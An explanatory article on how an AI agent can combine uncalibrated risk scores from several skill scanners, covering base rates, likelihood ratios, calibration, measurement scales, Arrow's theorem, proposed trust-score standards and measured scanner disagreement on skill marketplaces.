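# Combining uncalibrated risk scores from many producers into one decision by an agent

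## Risk scores, probabilities and the decision an agent faces

AI agents are programs built on language models that carry out tasks for a user with some independence. Many can gain new abilities by installing skills, which are bundles of instructions and code that strangers publish on open marketplaces. A skill can often access whatever the agent can, including files, passwords and the network, so a malicious one can do real damage. Security firms and researchers have built scanners that inspect a skill and score how dangerous it is. An agent that uses several scanners gets several scores, each on a scale chosen by the scanner's maker, and has to decide from them whether to install the skill.

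Suppose an agent is about to install a skill and has three risk scores for it: 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, 35 on a scale from 0 to 100, and 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. The people, companies or programs that issue such scores are the producers, and the agent that must act on them is the consumer. The agent may know very little about the scores beyond their scales, and it can't tell from the number alone whether 35 out of 100 is ordinary or alarming.

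Real marketplaces already come close to this. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* announced that the public directory skills.sh shows users reports from three security firms, Gen, Socket and Snyk, before they add a skill. *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the directory's size at over 1.3 million skills in October 2026. The paper also describes a skill for sending voice messages that passes an access token to a script on the command line. Snyk's scanner rated the handling of that token a high-severity risk and blocked the skill. Gen's and Socket's scanners passed it with no finding about the token, and a scanner on a second marketplace passed it with a medium-severity finding about missing user warnings.

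### What a risk score measures

A risk score is a number meant to rise with the danger of an item. Many are totals of points. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) gives the example of CHADS2, a score for judging a patient's risk of stroke. Heart failure, hypertension, diabetes and an age of 75 or more count for one point each, and an earlier stroke counts for two. The total is not a probability, and a table is needed to convert it into one. The risk is 1.9% at zero points, 5.9% at three and 18.2% at six, the highest possible score.

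Skill scanners tend to assign points without providing a table that converts them to probabilities. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, an open-source scanner, adds 50 points for each critical finding, 25 for a high one, 10 for a medium one and 5 for a low one, and multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill contains executable scripts. It recommends against installing anything that scores above 50. By that rule, a skill with a script and two high-severity findings scores 65. The sample report on the project's own page shows 78 for such a skill, so the published rule may be incomplete. The calculation doesn't use data on how often skills are malicious, so a score of 65 does not mean that 65 in 100 such skills are malicious, and NVIDIA doesn't present it that way.

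Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) built *SkillsMetric*, a research scanner that combines five kinds of code analysis into a points total from 0 to 100, using weights they set by hand. They ran it over 138,133 real skills, and the highest-scoring ones were mostly legitimate security tools, such as penetration-testing kits, which have to contain the code of a break-in to test for one. The score rose with dangerous-looking content, which overlaps with malice but is not the same thing.

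Other scores measure something other than probability, such as severity. Software vulnerabilities have a CVSS score from 0 to 10, which measures how severe a flaw is. Many also have an EPSS score, which is the probability that someone will try to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. CMS's *Assessing vulnerability risks with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2023), guidance from the US agency that runs Medicare, describes a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 and an EPSS score of 0.00083. Both scores can be right, because a flaw can be close to the maximum severity and still have less than one chance in a thousand of being attacked in that period.

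Some scores, such as trust scores, rise with safety instead of risk. OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, rates code projects from 0 to 10, with 10 the best. Its maintainers call every step of the scoring "opinionated" and note that projects can reach the same total in different ways. One product can also use both directions. Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites* explains that a reCAPTCHA score of 1.0 marks a visitor as very likely legitimate, while in the same service a score of 1.0 for text-message fraud means high confidence that fraud is under way. If a safe visitor scores 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second, and a dangerous one scores 0.1 and 0.9, averaging the two scores gives 0.5 for both visitors. Subtracting the trust score from 1 fixes the direction, but the result is still not a probability.

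### From base rate to probability

Ideally, the agent would know the probability that a skill is malicious given its scores. Calculating that probability starts with the base rate, which is the share of malicious skills in the population the agent faces. This rate varies widely. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a survey that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%, and a warning from Cisco that a single campaign had planted over 800 malicious skills in the ClawHub registry, roughly 20% of its contents at the time.

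The base rate also depends on which event one counts. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) separates threats (signs of malice) from risks (capabilities that would expose the user if something went wrong). On ClawHub, 3.6% of listings showed threats and 65.6% showed risks. On the marketplace skillsmp, the figures were 6.6% and 39.0%. Skillsmp therefore had the higher rate of threats and ClawHub the higher rate of risks, although only the ordering by risk has held up as the data changed. An agent that borrows a base rate needs to check which event its source counted.

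Odds make the next step easier. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1−p), so a base rate of 2% is odds of 0.02/0.98, or 1 to 49. The evidence in a score enters through its likelihood ratio: how many times more often that score occurs on bad items than on good ones. Bayes' rule then takes a short form:

odds after the score = odds before the score × likelihood ratio

Chen and colleagues tested their scanner on 266 malicious and 2,000 benign skills. At a cut-off of 25 points, it flagged 62.4% of the malicious skills, and 63.4% of everything it flagged was malicious. That implies about 166 correct flags and 96 false ones, so it flagged 4.8% of the benign skills. A flag is therefore 62.4/4.8, or about 13, times as common on a malicious skill as on a benign one. At a 2% base rate, a flag raises the odds that a skill is malicious from 1:49 to 13:49, which is a probability of 21%. At the survey's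 base rate of 0.16%, the probability would be 2%, and during the ClawHub campaign it would have been about 76%. The published 63.4% applies to a test set in which the researchers chose to make nearly one skill in eight malicious.

A likelihood ratio measured in one population also holds in another if the two differ only in their ratio of bad to good cases. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024), which deals with medical prediction, explains why. The share of bad cases a test catches and the share of good cases it clears are each measured within one group, so changing only the relative sizes of the groups affects neither. This is a strong condition, because the kinds of bad case can change too. Chen and colleagues' scanner caught 93% of skills that steal data and none of those that destroy files with ordinary shell commands, so a shift in attackers'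 methods would change the ratio of 13 even at a constant base rate. The 13 is also a rough figure. In cross-validation, where they repeatedly held back part of the data for testing, the same researchers got a precision of 89% at almost the same detection rate, which would put the ratio above 60 on the same mix of skills.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which is zero at 50%, negative below it, and −3.89 at 2%. A likelihood ratio of 13 adds 2.56, giving −1.33, which converts back to the same 21%. A second flag of equal strength would add another 2.56 and bring the probability to 78% if the two scanners' errors are independent, but it would add nothing if the second scanner only repeats the first one's check.

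### Ranking well and being calibrated

Discrimination and calibration are separate qualities of a risk score. Discrimination is how well the score ranks bad items above good ones, whatever its scale. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the cut-off moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad item scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than random. Calibration is how closely the scores, read as probabilities, match the share of items that turn out bad. If a score is well calibrated, about 10% of the items given 10% turn out bad.

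Good ranking does not guarantee good calibration, or the reverse. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) gives two extreme examples. One model returns slightly more than 0.5 for every bad item and slightly less for every good one, so it ranks them perfectly but its probabilities are badly wrong. The other returns the base rate for every item, which makes it perfectly calibrated but unable to distinguish between items.

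Two measures quantify this. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) use both to grade language models' forecasts. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, coded 0 or 1, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 that a skill is malicious scores 0.04 if it is and 0.64 if it is harmless. The expected calibration error groups the forecasts into ten bins of equal width. It is the average gap between each bin's mean forecast and the share of its events that happened, weighted by the number of forecasts in the bin. The table shows both measures for Petersen and colleagues' two cases, with 2% of skills malicious, and for a calibrated forecaster that follows the flags of Chen and colleagues' scanner.

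| Forecast | AUC | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 for each malicious skill, 0.49 for each good one | 1.00 | 0.240 | 0.49 |
| 0.02 for every skill | 0.50 | 0.0196 | 0 |
| 0.21 for a flagged skill, 0.008 for any other | 0.79 | 0.0173 | 0 |

A consumer who chose by Brier score alone would discard the perfect ranking and keep the constant. The Brier score combines discrimination with calibration, and when bad items are rare, a forecaster can score well by always giving a low number. The scanner's flags improve the score from 0.0196 to 0.0173, which looks trivial compared with how much they help an agent decide whether to install something. Calibration error has a similar weakness. When one outcome is rare, a model that gives every case the same score can look well calibrated, so Ustun and Rudin report AUC as well.

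The defect in the first row is also the easier one to repair. Anyone who has seen enough outcomes can recalibrate the scores by relabelling 0.51 as "almost certainly malicious" and 0.49 as "almost certainly fine", but no relabelling helps the constant forecaster. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) calls discrimination "the hard part" and calibration "the fixable part". It supports this with a proposition that a recalibration map which never reverses the order of two scores leaves the AUC unchanged. That is slightly too broad, because a map with a flat stretch can tie items that the original score ranked apart, and a completely flat map would bring any AUC to 0.5. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) has a safer version that covers only strictly increasing maps. A high published AUC is therefore evidence that a producer ranks items well, but not evidence about whether its 0.80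 means 80%.

### Two skills and three producers

The following example and its figures are invented. Of the skills an agent encounters, 2% are malicious. Producer A scores them from 0 to 1, producer B from 0 to 100 and producer C from 0 to 10, and a higher score is always meant to signal more danger. Blocking a good skill carries a loss of 1, for the lost usefulness, and allowing a malicious one carries a loss of 20. Correct decisions carry no loss. The agent must decide whether to allow or block each of two skills, and neither B nor C scores one higher than the other.

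| | Producer A (0 to 1) | Producer B (0 to 100) | Producer C (0 to 10) | Average after rescaling to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill 1 | 0.80 | 35 | 7.2 | 0.62 |
| Skill 2 | 0.10 | 35 | 7.2 | 0.39 |

The obvious way to combine the scores is to divide B's by 100 and C's by 10, then take the mean of all three. For skill 1 the mean is (0.80 + 0.35 + 0.72)/3, or 0.62, and for skill 2 it is (0.10 + 0.35 + 0.72)/3, or 0.39. With a cut-off at 0.5, the agent blocks skill 1 and allows skill 2.

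The two verdicts differ only because of producer A's score. The division also assumes that the top of each scale represents the same amount of danger, which none of the producers has guaranteed. Neither the 2% base rate nor the two losses appear in the arithmetic, although the losses alone determine how probable malice must be before blocking has the lower expected loss. If 0.39 were a 39% chance of malice, it would be strange to let skill 2 through with a loss of 20 at stake. If 0.39 is not a probability, the agent has no reason yet to compare it with 0.5.

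## When two scores can be compared

The average of several risk scores is meaningful only if the scores are commensurable, meaning they measure the same quantity on the same scale. They must concern the same event, such as "this skill is malicious", in the same population and over the same period. A given number must also stand for the same amount of danger whichever producer issued it, and a shared range does not guarantee this.

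Differences in population and period are easy to overlook. If two producers both relied on a flag from Chen and colleagues' scanner, one could publish 0.21 for a skill because it calibrated for a marketplace where 2% of skills are malicious, and the other could publish 0.76 for the same skill because it calibrated for ClawHub during the malware campaign. The period also changes the score. A flaw with a 10% chance of attack in every 30 days has a 72% chance of at least one attack within a year, if the 30-day periods are independent.

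### Which relabellings a scale permits

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to find out whether human sensation is measurable. In 1940 its 19 members were still divided, mainly over what "measurement" meant. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens responded in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) by classifying scales according to how their numbers can be changed without making the scale worse.

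| Scale | Permitted relabelling | Example | Summary that becomes valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one swap of labels | Numbers on football shirts | Most common value |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Median |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding another | Celsius and Fahrenheit | Mean |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, weight | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |

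On this view, a statement about measurements is meaningful only if it stays true under every permitted relabelling. "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" fails, because 20 and 10 degrees Celsius are 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit. A producer who promises only that a higher score means more danger has an ordinal scale, and could replace every score with its square root without breaking that promise. A calibrated probability permits no relabelling, because changing 0.2 to 0.3 changes the prediction.

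Comparing means is not meaningful on ordinal scales, because rescaling one producer's scores can change which item has the higher mean even when that producer's ranking stays the same. Suppose item X gets 0.2 from one producer and 0.9 from another, while item Y gets 0.5 from both. X has the higher mean, 0.55 against 0.50. If the second producer instead publishes the square roots of its scores, its 0.9 becomes 0.95 and its 0.5 becomes 0.71. X then averages 0.57 and Y averages 0.60, so Y has the higher mean without any new information about either item.

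The same change would reverse the agent's decision on skill 2, which the agent allowed because its average score of 0.39 was below the cut-off of 0.5. If producers B and C had published square roots, their rescaled scores would be 0.59 and 0.85 instead of 0.35 and 0.72. The average would then be 0.51, and the agent would block the skill.

Taking the maximum instead of the mean doesn't help. X has the higher maximum, 0.9 against Y's 0.5. But if the second producer publishes the seventh power of each of its scores, its 0.9 for X becomes 0.48. Y then has the higher maximum, because its 0.5 comes from the first producer and doesn't change.

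*Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) describes which rules for combining ordinal scores remain valid when the scores are relabelled without changing their order. If all the inputs share one ordinal scale, any relabelling applies to all of them at once, and the median remains valid. It can therefore combine ratings from three reviewers who fill in the same form, with the same definitions of low, medium and high. If each input has its own ordinal scale, the only valid rules either follow a single input and ignore the rest, or give the same answer whatever the inputs are. Scales with fixed ends are a small exception. Relabelling can't move the top of a 0-to-100 scale, so an agent may sensibly block anything that gets the maximum score from at least one producer, though few items will.

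### Hard cases

Calibration alone does not make it meaningful to average two scores. Suppose one calibrated producer gives a skill a 10% chance of stealing data and another gives it a 30% chance of deleting files. The agent can conclude that deletion is the likelier harm, but the mean, 20%, is not the probability of either harm or of both together. The chance of at least one harm is between 30%, if every skill that steals data also deletes files, and 40%, if none does. The agent can't narrow that range without knowing how often the harms occur together.

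Two calibrated producers can also disagree about the same event because they hold different information. In the earlier comparison, one forecaster gave every skill a 2% chance of being malicious and another gave flagged skills 21%, and both were calibrated. Their forecasts for a flagged skill can be compared, so the mean of 11.5% is a meaningful estimate of the chance of malice. But it's a poor estimate, because the first forecaster hasn't looked at the skill and has nothing to add to the second's 21%.

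Severity and likelihood are different quantities, as with the flaw that had a CVSS score of 9.8 and an EPSS probability of 0.00083. Averaging them makes no sense, but multiplying a probability by a loss gives an expected loss when the loss is on a ratio scale, such as money. Marichal and Mesiar cite a supporting result that, for inputs on independent ratio scales, the meaningful continuous rules are products of powers of the inputs.

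Severity scores, unlike amounts of money, may not be proportional to damage, so multiplying them by the chance of attack can misrank flaws. For example, a flaw with severity 9.8 and a 10% chance of attack gives a product of 0.98, while one with severity 4.9 and a 30% chance gives 1.47, so the second looks worse. If damage grows with the square of the severity score, the products are 9.6 and 7.2, and the first is worse.

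Composite scores hide several such choices in one number. The *Trust Index Open Specification* (2026), a set of rules for services that rate agents, requires five separate scores from 0 to 100, for integrity, identity, solvency, behavior and safety. It still allows a composite but marks it as deprecated. In its example, a travel-booking agent has a composite of 69 and a trading bot has 62. Weighting each of the five scores at 20% reproduces both composites. But the travel agent scores only 15 on solvency, while the bot scores 85. If solvency's weight rises above 27% and the other four scores share the rest equally, the bot has the higher composite.

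A vector of five scores lets the consumer choose weights that suit its next action, such as reading a web page or sending money. But a solvency score of 15 from one service may not mean the same as a 15 from another, because the specification lets each service choose how to calculate the score for each dimension.

### The case against combining unlike scores

An agent that holds three uncalibrated scores and nothing else faces an argument that it should not combine them at all:

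1. A conclusion from scores is meaningful only if it holds under every relabelling that the scales permit.
2. The producer of an uncalibrated score guarantees only the order of the items, so its scale permits every relabelling that keeps the order.
3. Producers design their scales separately, so a change to one scale leaves the others as they were.
4. Under separate relabelling, no rule that draws on two or more of the scores survives, apart from rules about the ends of the scales.

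The agent must therefore pick one producer and ignore the rest. The third premise describes how the market works, and the fourth is Marichal and Mesiar's theorem. That leaves two premises to examine, the demand for invariance and the claim about what the agent can know.

Statisticians have disputed the demand for invariance since Stevens made it. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objected that people who rely on the scale types ignore the classical criticisms and later developments in data analysis. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, traces much of the dispute to two different aims. In representational measurement, numbers stand for real relations among objects, as lengths do for rods laid end to end. In operational measurement, the aim is to predict, which a number can help do without representing anything.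 An agent mostly uses scores to predict, so a score of 35 is useful if it helps the agent tell which skills will turn out malicious, even if it doesn't correspond to some amount of danger inside the skill.

Psychologists routinely averaged ordinal data, and in 1946 Stevens allowed the practice "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often led to fruitful results. That justification requires someone to check the results, so an agent that has never seen an outcome can't claim that its average of three scores predicts well.

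A producer may guarantee only the order of its scores, but the agent can learn what each score indicates by recording what happened to the items that the producer scored. Suppose a producer gave a score of 60 to 20% of the skills that turned out malicious and to 5% of those that turned out fine. That score is four times as common among malicious skills as among fine ones, so its likelihood ratio is four. If the producer starts to publish the square roots of its scores, 60 becomes 7.7, but the ratio is still four once the agent relabels its record to match. The ratio would also stay the same if the producer used colours instead of numbers, so even a nominal scale is enough to calculate it.

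In this approach the agent turns each score into a ratio that expresses evidence about one event. The ratios can be compared even when the scores can't, so the agent never has to compare 35 out of 100 with 7.2 out of 10. The scores needn't measure the same quantity either. A severity score can be evidence about exploitation if severe flaws attract more attacks, and the agent can estimate the strength of that evidence from the record of past outcomes. That record must cover the right event and a population like the agent's own, with scores on a scale that the producer has not changed without notice, or the argument against combining the scores still holds.

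### Ranks, percentiles and Arrow's theorem

Percentiles seem to make scores comparable without outcome data. An agent that has seen many of a producer's scores can replace each one with the percentage of that producer's items that scored lower. Percentiles don't change under any order-preserving relabelling, such as taking square roots, and every producer's percentiles run from 0 to 100. Marichal and Mesiar's theorem doesn't rule out this comparison because percentiles also use information about how each producer's scores are distributed over a population.

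Percentiles don't show how dangerous a skill is. If a producer ranks skills perfectly, a skill at its 90th percentile is certainly malicious in a registry where 20% of skills are malicious, but a skill at its 99th percentile is certainly harmless in a registry where 0.16% are. Percentiles also don't show how good the producer is, since even random scores have a 99th percentile. And they are comparable across producers only if the producers scored similar populations. A firm that scans only skills that users have reported will place an average skill at a much lower percentile than a firm that scans everything.

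Often the agent doesn't have enough scores to compute a percentile and can only rank the items in front of it. In the running example that gives all the power to producer A, because B and C score the two skills equally. With three or more items, rankings run into a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 about voting. Let the producers be voters and the items be candidates. Arrow proved that no rule for turning two or more rankings of at least three items into one overall ranking can meet all of these demands:

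- The rule accepts any combination of rankings and always returns a consistent overall ranking.
- If every producer ranks one item above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of two items depends only on how each producer orders those two, and not on other items.
- No single producer's ranking always decides the outcome.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) shows the conflict in real data. The paper uses a benchmark that tests language models on 57 subjects and records accuracy, running time and answer length. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so majority voting has no winner. The researchers found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Because they searched many sets of three metrics, this count shows that cycles are easy to find, but not that a typical set has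 one.

Averaging ranks avoids cycles but makes the order of two items depend on a third. In world history, Claude-3-Opus was third among 15 models by average rank, and GPT-3.5 was fifth. The researchers then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude-3-Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Claude-3-Opus therefore dropped a place on speed while GPT-3.5 did not, which put Claude-3-Opus behind GPT-3.5 overall. Adding one model caused a flip of this kind in 44 subjects. An attacker who can list extra skills on a marketplace could use the same effect to move a rival up or down.

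Arrow's theorem is a limited obstacle because it applies only to rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings, and real rankings may have more structure. Gordienko and colleagues study the case where models can be placed on a line so that each metric ranks models lower the further they are from its preferred point. Majority voting then gives a consistent order. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tried. Producers who all detect the same kind of malice should mostly agree, which makes voting cycles rarer, but an agent can't assume that all its producers detect the same kind.

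The theorem also applies only to rules that use the order of the items and nothing else. A mean of calibrated probabilities for the same event also uses the size of each probability, and its ordering of two items does not depend on any third. The agent has to decide whether to install one skill, and even a consistent ranking would not be enough for that, because the safest item on a list can still be malicious.

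### Proposals for a common trust score

Several groups want to standardise the trust scores that agents receive about one another, but they disagree about what to standardise.

*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), known as AGTP-TRUST, standardises the format of scores but not how they are calculated. It is part of a proposed protocol for communication between agents. Version 03 appeared on 30 October 2026 as an internet draft, a working document without official standing. A score must lie between 0 and 1, include the time it was calculated and carry the issuer's signature. Consumers treat a score without a time as absent. The recommended maximum age ranges from 24 hours for a read-only query down to 30 seconds for a payment. Consumers should ignore scores from issuers they don't recognise, or treat them as information only.

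Hood models trust providers on credit bureaus. Experian, Equifax and TransUnion gather evidence about the same people, calculate scores with proprietary methods and often disagree, and lenders choose which bureau to rely on for each decision. Hood calls the calculation a trust provider's "intellectual property and competitive differentiator". Letting each provider choose its own calculation gives providers a reason to compete and lets them weigh evidence differently for different kinds of risk. It also lets the existing bureaus join without rebuilding their systems. Experian (2026) has already entered the field, but its service links agents to the consumers behind them, which is more about identity than scoring.

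The analogy with credit scores leaves out that lenders see who repays, so they can work out the default rate at each score from each bureau. An agent that meets a stranger rarely has comparable data on outcomes.

The draft's scale doesn't make up for it either. Hood describes only three points: 0 for no trust, 0.5 for neutral and 1 for maximum trust, and leaves the values in between to the issuer. These points rule out taking square roots, which would move 0.5 to 0.71, but other changes of scale can still alter which mean is higher. If the second producer in the example of X and Y gave 0.7 wherever it now gives 0.9, its ranking and all three points would stay the same, but X's mean would fall from 0.55 to 0.45, below Y's 0.50.

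The neutral point isn't a probability either. A new agent with no history should get a score between 0.40 and 0.60, but if 2% of agents are malicious, its chance of being harmless is 98%. A consumer who read a score of 0.5 as the probability that the agent is harmless would estimate the risk at 50% instead of 2%, which is 25 times too high.

Others want every producer to calculate scores the same way. In *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, Sharma, Uttam and Kumar (2026) propose a score for the tools that agents from different vendors share when they run mobile networks. It starts at 100 and falls by weighted penalties for problems such as drifting recommendations and worse network performance. In their example, penalties of 18, 10 and 3 points bring a tool down to 69, just under the threshold of 70 for closer monitoring. They chose a simple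 sum because, across vendors, "all parties must agree on how trust scores are derived."

Their proposal doesn't go that far, though. Each operator sets its own weights, and the three Ericsson researchers call the formulas illustrative. If an operator moved two-thirds of the weight on drift to a penalty the tool had not incurred, the same evidence would give a score of 81 instead of 69, and the tool would keep its full privileges. A fixed formula would also depend on honest inputs, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that vendors have an incentive to exaggerate the faults of competitors' tools and play down their own.

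Hashgraph Online (HOL) goes further and publishes its weights. Its *HCS-25 AI Trust Score* says that star ratings, success rates and leaderboard positions can't be compared directly. Its draft method converts every signal to a scale from 0 to 100 and takes a weighted mean, so anyone with the same inputs can recompute the result and dispute it. This is an advantage over a secret formula, but it is still the rescale-and-average method that failed earlier.

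The way a raw rating is converted can change the score considerably. HOL's *HCS-25 (Appendix): Trust Signal Catalog (Informative)* includes a score for language models that depends on the lowest and highest ratings in the current list. With models rated 1200, 1300 and 1600, the middle one gets 25. The middle model would get 50 if the top one were rated 1400, or if the ratings were converted by rank, which HOL permits for ratings of this kind. Missing data create another problem, because HOL calculates the total from whichever components are present. An agent with 99.7 for uptime and 73.1 for customer feedback, equally weighted, averages 86.4, while an agent with the same uptime and no feedback gets 99.7.

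Published rules can replace a numeric score. *Portable Trust for AI Agents*, by Gomes Marques, describes four levels that the company asqav assigns to agents. An agent is at L0 if it has no signed activity in the last 30 days and at L1 if it has at least one signed action. It reaches L2 if its owner has also enabled at least one policy, and L3 if it has also had no revocation or suspension in 90 days. Two auditors with the same records will arrive at the same level, and if they disagree with it, they can dispute the published rules rather than a private scoring method.

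Each level therefore has an exact meaning, unlike a score of 0.78 under AGTP-TRUST, but that meaning has little to do with danger. Under the current rules, a new agent could reach L3, which asqav labels "Autonomous", on its first day with one signed action and one enabled policy, because it has had no time to be suspended. A malicious agent that nobody has caught can also qualify.

A shared range makes scores look comparable even when they are not. When one score is 35 and another is 7.2, the consumer can see that at least one needs converting. When both are between 0 and 1, signed and fresh, the consumer can't tell from the data that averaging them could be a mistake. The *Trust Index Open Specification* invites this mistake. It says its common format makes evaluations comparable across providers, yet it allows two providers to return different scores from identical evidence, "just as two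 credit bureaus" do.

HOL's *HCS-25 (Signal): Output Verification Summary (Informative)* contains a more useful kind of rule. It requires services that check agents' outputs to return calibrated confidence scores, which gives the numbers a meaning that can be tested against outcomes. Hood requires a common direction, which prevents consumers from confusing trust scores with risk scores. Hood also requires a signature and a date, which let a consumer file each score under its issuer and later check it against what the agent did. The consumer would then build the track record it needs for each issuer.

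## How far real scorers disagree

An agent that keeps such a record for several producers will find that they often disagree. Studies from 2025 and 2026 measured agreement among scanners of agent skills and among systems that score software vulnerabilities, and most found very little. Some of the disagreement is error, but much of it arises because the scorers measure different things or because of the statistic the researchers chose.

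### Three scanners on one registry

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills, the latest public versions on ClawHub at the end of May 2026. VirusTotal runs files through about seventy antivirus engines and checks the reputation of links and domains. A static analyser searches code and text for dangerous patterns, such as exposed passwords. NVIDIA's SkillSpector judges a skill's instructions and declared capabilities, partly with a language model. The paper counts a skill as flagged by a scanner if that scanner labelled it suspicious or malicious.

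By that count, VirusTotal flagged 7.75% of the skills, the static analyser 6.57% and SkillSpector 48.71%. Only 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total, were flagged by all three. Of the 35,600 skills with at least one flag, 81.9% had exactly one.

These figures make the scanners' disagreement look larger than it is. The static analyser flagged only 6.57% of the skills, so the three scanners could not have agreed on flagging more than that. SkillSpector, which flags nearly half of all skills, produced 91% of the flags raised by only one scanner. All three scanners flagged 468 skills, almost three times the roughly 167 expected if they had flagged skills independently.

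The Jaccard overlap of two scanners is the number of items both flagged divided by the number at least one flagged. VirusTotal and the static analyser both flagged 586 skills, and at least one of them flagged 9,073, so their overlap is 0.065.

Jaccard overlap ignores the skills that both scanners passed, and it doesn't allow for chance. Cohen's kappa does both:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

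VirusTotal and the static analyser gave the same result, flagged or not, for 87.42% of the skills. If each had flagged skills at random at its actual rate, they would have agreed on 86.70%, because both passed most skills. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore 0.72/13.30, or 0.054.

| Pair of scanners | Jaccard overlap | Kappa | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
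| VirusTotal and static analyser | 0.065 | 0.054 | 0.91 |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 0.094 | 0.045 | 0.16 |
| Static analyser and SkillSpector | 0.104 | 0.082 | 0.14 |

The last column shows the kappa each pair would have reached if the scanner with more flags had flagged everything the other one did. VirusTotal and the static analyser flag similar numbers of skills and could have reached 0.91, so their kappa of 0.054 suggests that they flag different skills. The static analyser and SkillSpector could not have exceeded 0.14 at their flag rates. Despite their low kappa, SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that the static analyser flagged, compared with 49% of all skills.

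### Different dangers and different names

Much of the disagreement reflects differences in what the scanners inspect. ClawHub uses a language model, nearly always GPT-5.5, to give every skill a final verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious, based on the scanners' reports and data about the skill's origin.

| ClawHub's verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by static analyser | Flagged by SkillSpector |
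|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% |

A VirusTotal flag was about ten times as common on skills with a malicious verdict as on the rest. A SkillSpector flag was about a seventh as common on malicious skills as on the rest, so an agent that read it as a sign of malice would have raised its risk estimate when it should have lowered it. Missing results may explain part of this, because the researchers counted a scan without a result as no flag.

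SkillSpector mostly measures how much damage a skill could do. It gave 100 out of 100 to a skill that copies the user's meeting notes to local files through an existing login, while ClawHub rated the same skill clean. Koc and colleagues, several of whom work for NVIDIA, consider both results correct because the skill does something sensitive but does it openly.

Scanners can also describe the same danger in different words, so Gao and colleagues, who documented the conflicting reports on the voice-message skill, translated each scanner's categories into a shared list of attack mechanisms. Four scanners' public reports on 386 marketplace skills gave 773 distinct pairs of skill and mechanism, and 79.9% of the pairs appeared in only one scanner's reports. The researchers also ran three open-source scanners on known malicious skills. Among the 317 skills with results from all three, 82.4% of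 the pairs came from only one scanner, so the scanners differed about as much when every skill was dangerous.

In one of those malicious skills, a command downloads a script and runs it immediately. Cisco's scanner classified the command as a supply-chain attack. Caterpillar, another of the three scanners, classified it as data exfiltration but described it as remote code execution. Although both scanners flagged the same command, their findings have no mechanism in common on the shared list.

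More of the gap between SkillSpector and Snyk came from one scanner reporting no mechanism than from the two using different names for the same one. At least one of them reported a mechanism for 206 of the marketplace skills, but only one did for 147 of those. Both reported mechanisms for the other 59, with no overlap in 37 cases. Some of those 37 may be further cases of one danger with two names, because the translation is based on category definitions rather than individual findings.

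### Flag rates across marketplaces

For *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. The marketplaces' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23.0% on skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory. Much of the gap between ClawHub and skills.sh seems to come from their scanners, although the skills may differ somewhat too. When the researchers ran Cisco's scanner on skills from both, it flagged 16.7% on ClawHub and 14.0% on skills.sh. A classifier they built on GPT-5.3 flagged 38.8% and 27.3%.

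The same scanner can flag very different shares of the same registry at different times. In Holzbauer and colleagues' data, from early 2026, VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills for which it had a result. In the data from the end of May, it flagged 8.0%. The registry had grown about fourfold in between, so the mix of skills had changed. The scanner may also have changed, or the two teams may have read its output differently. A likelihood ratio that an agent calculated in March could therefore have been badly out of date by June.

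The researchers also compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh that all five had analysed. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them. Of those, 6,032 (72%) had a flag from only one scanner, and 33 had flags from all five. The overlap between two scanners can vary greatly depending on which scanner's flags it is measured against. The GPT-5.3 classifier flagged 33% of the skills that Cisco's scanner flagged, but Cisco's scanner flagged only 10% of the skills that the classifier flagged, because the classifier flagged about three times as many skills.

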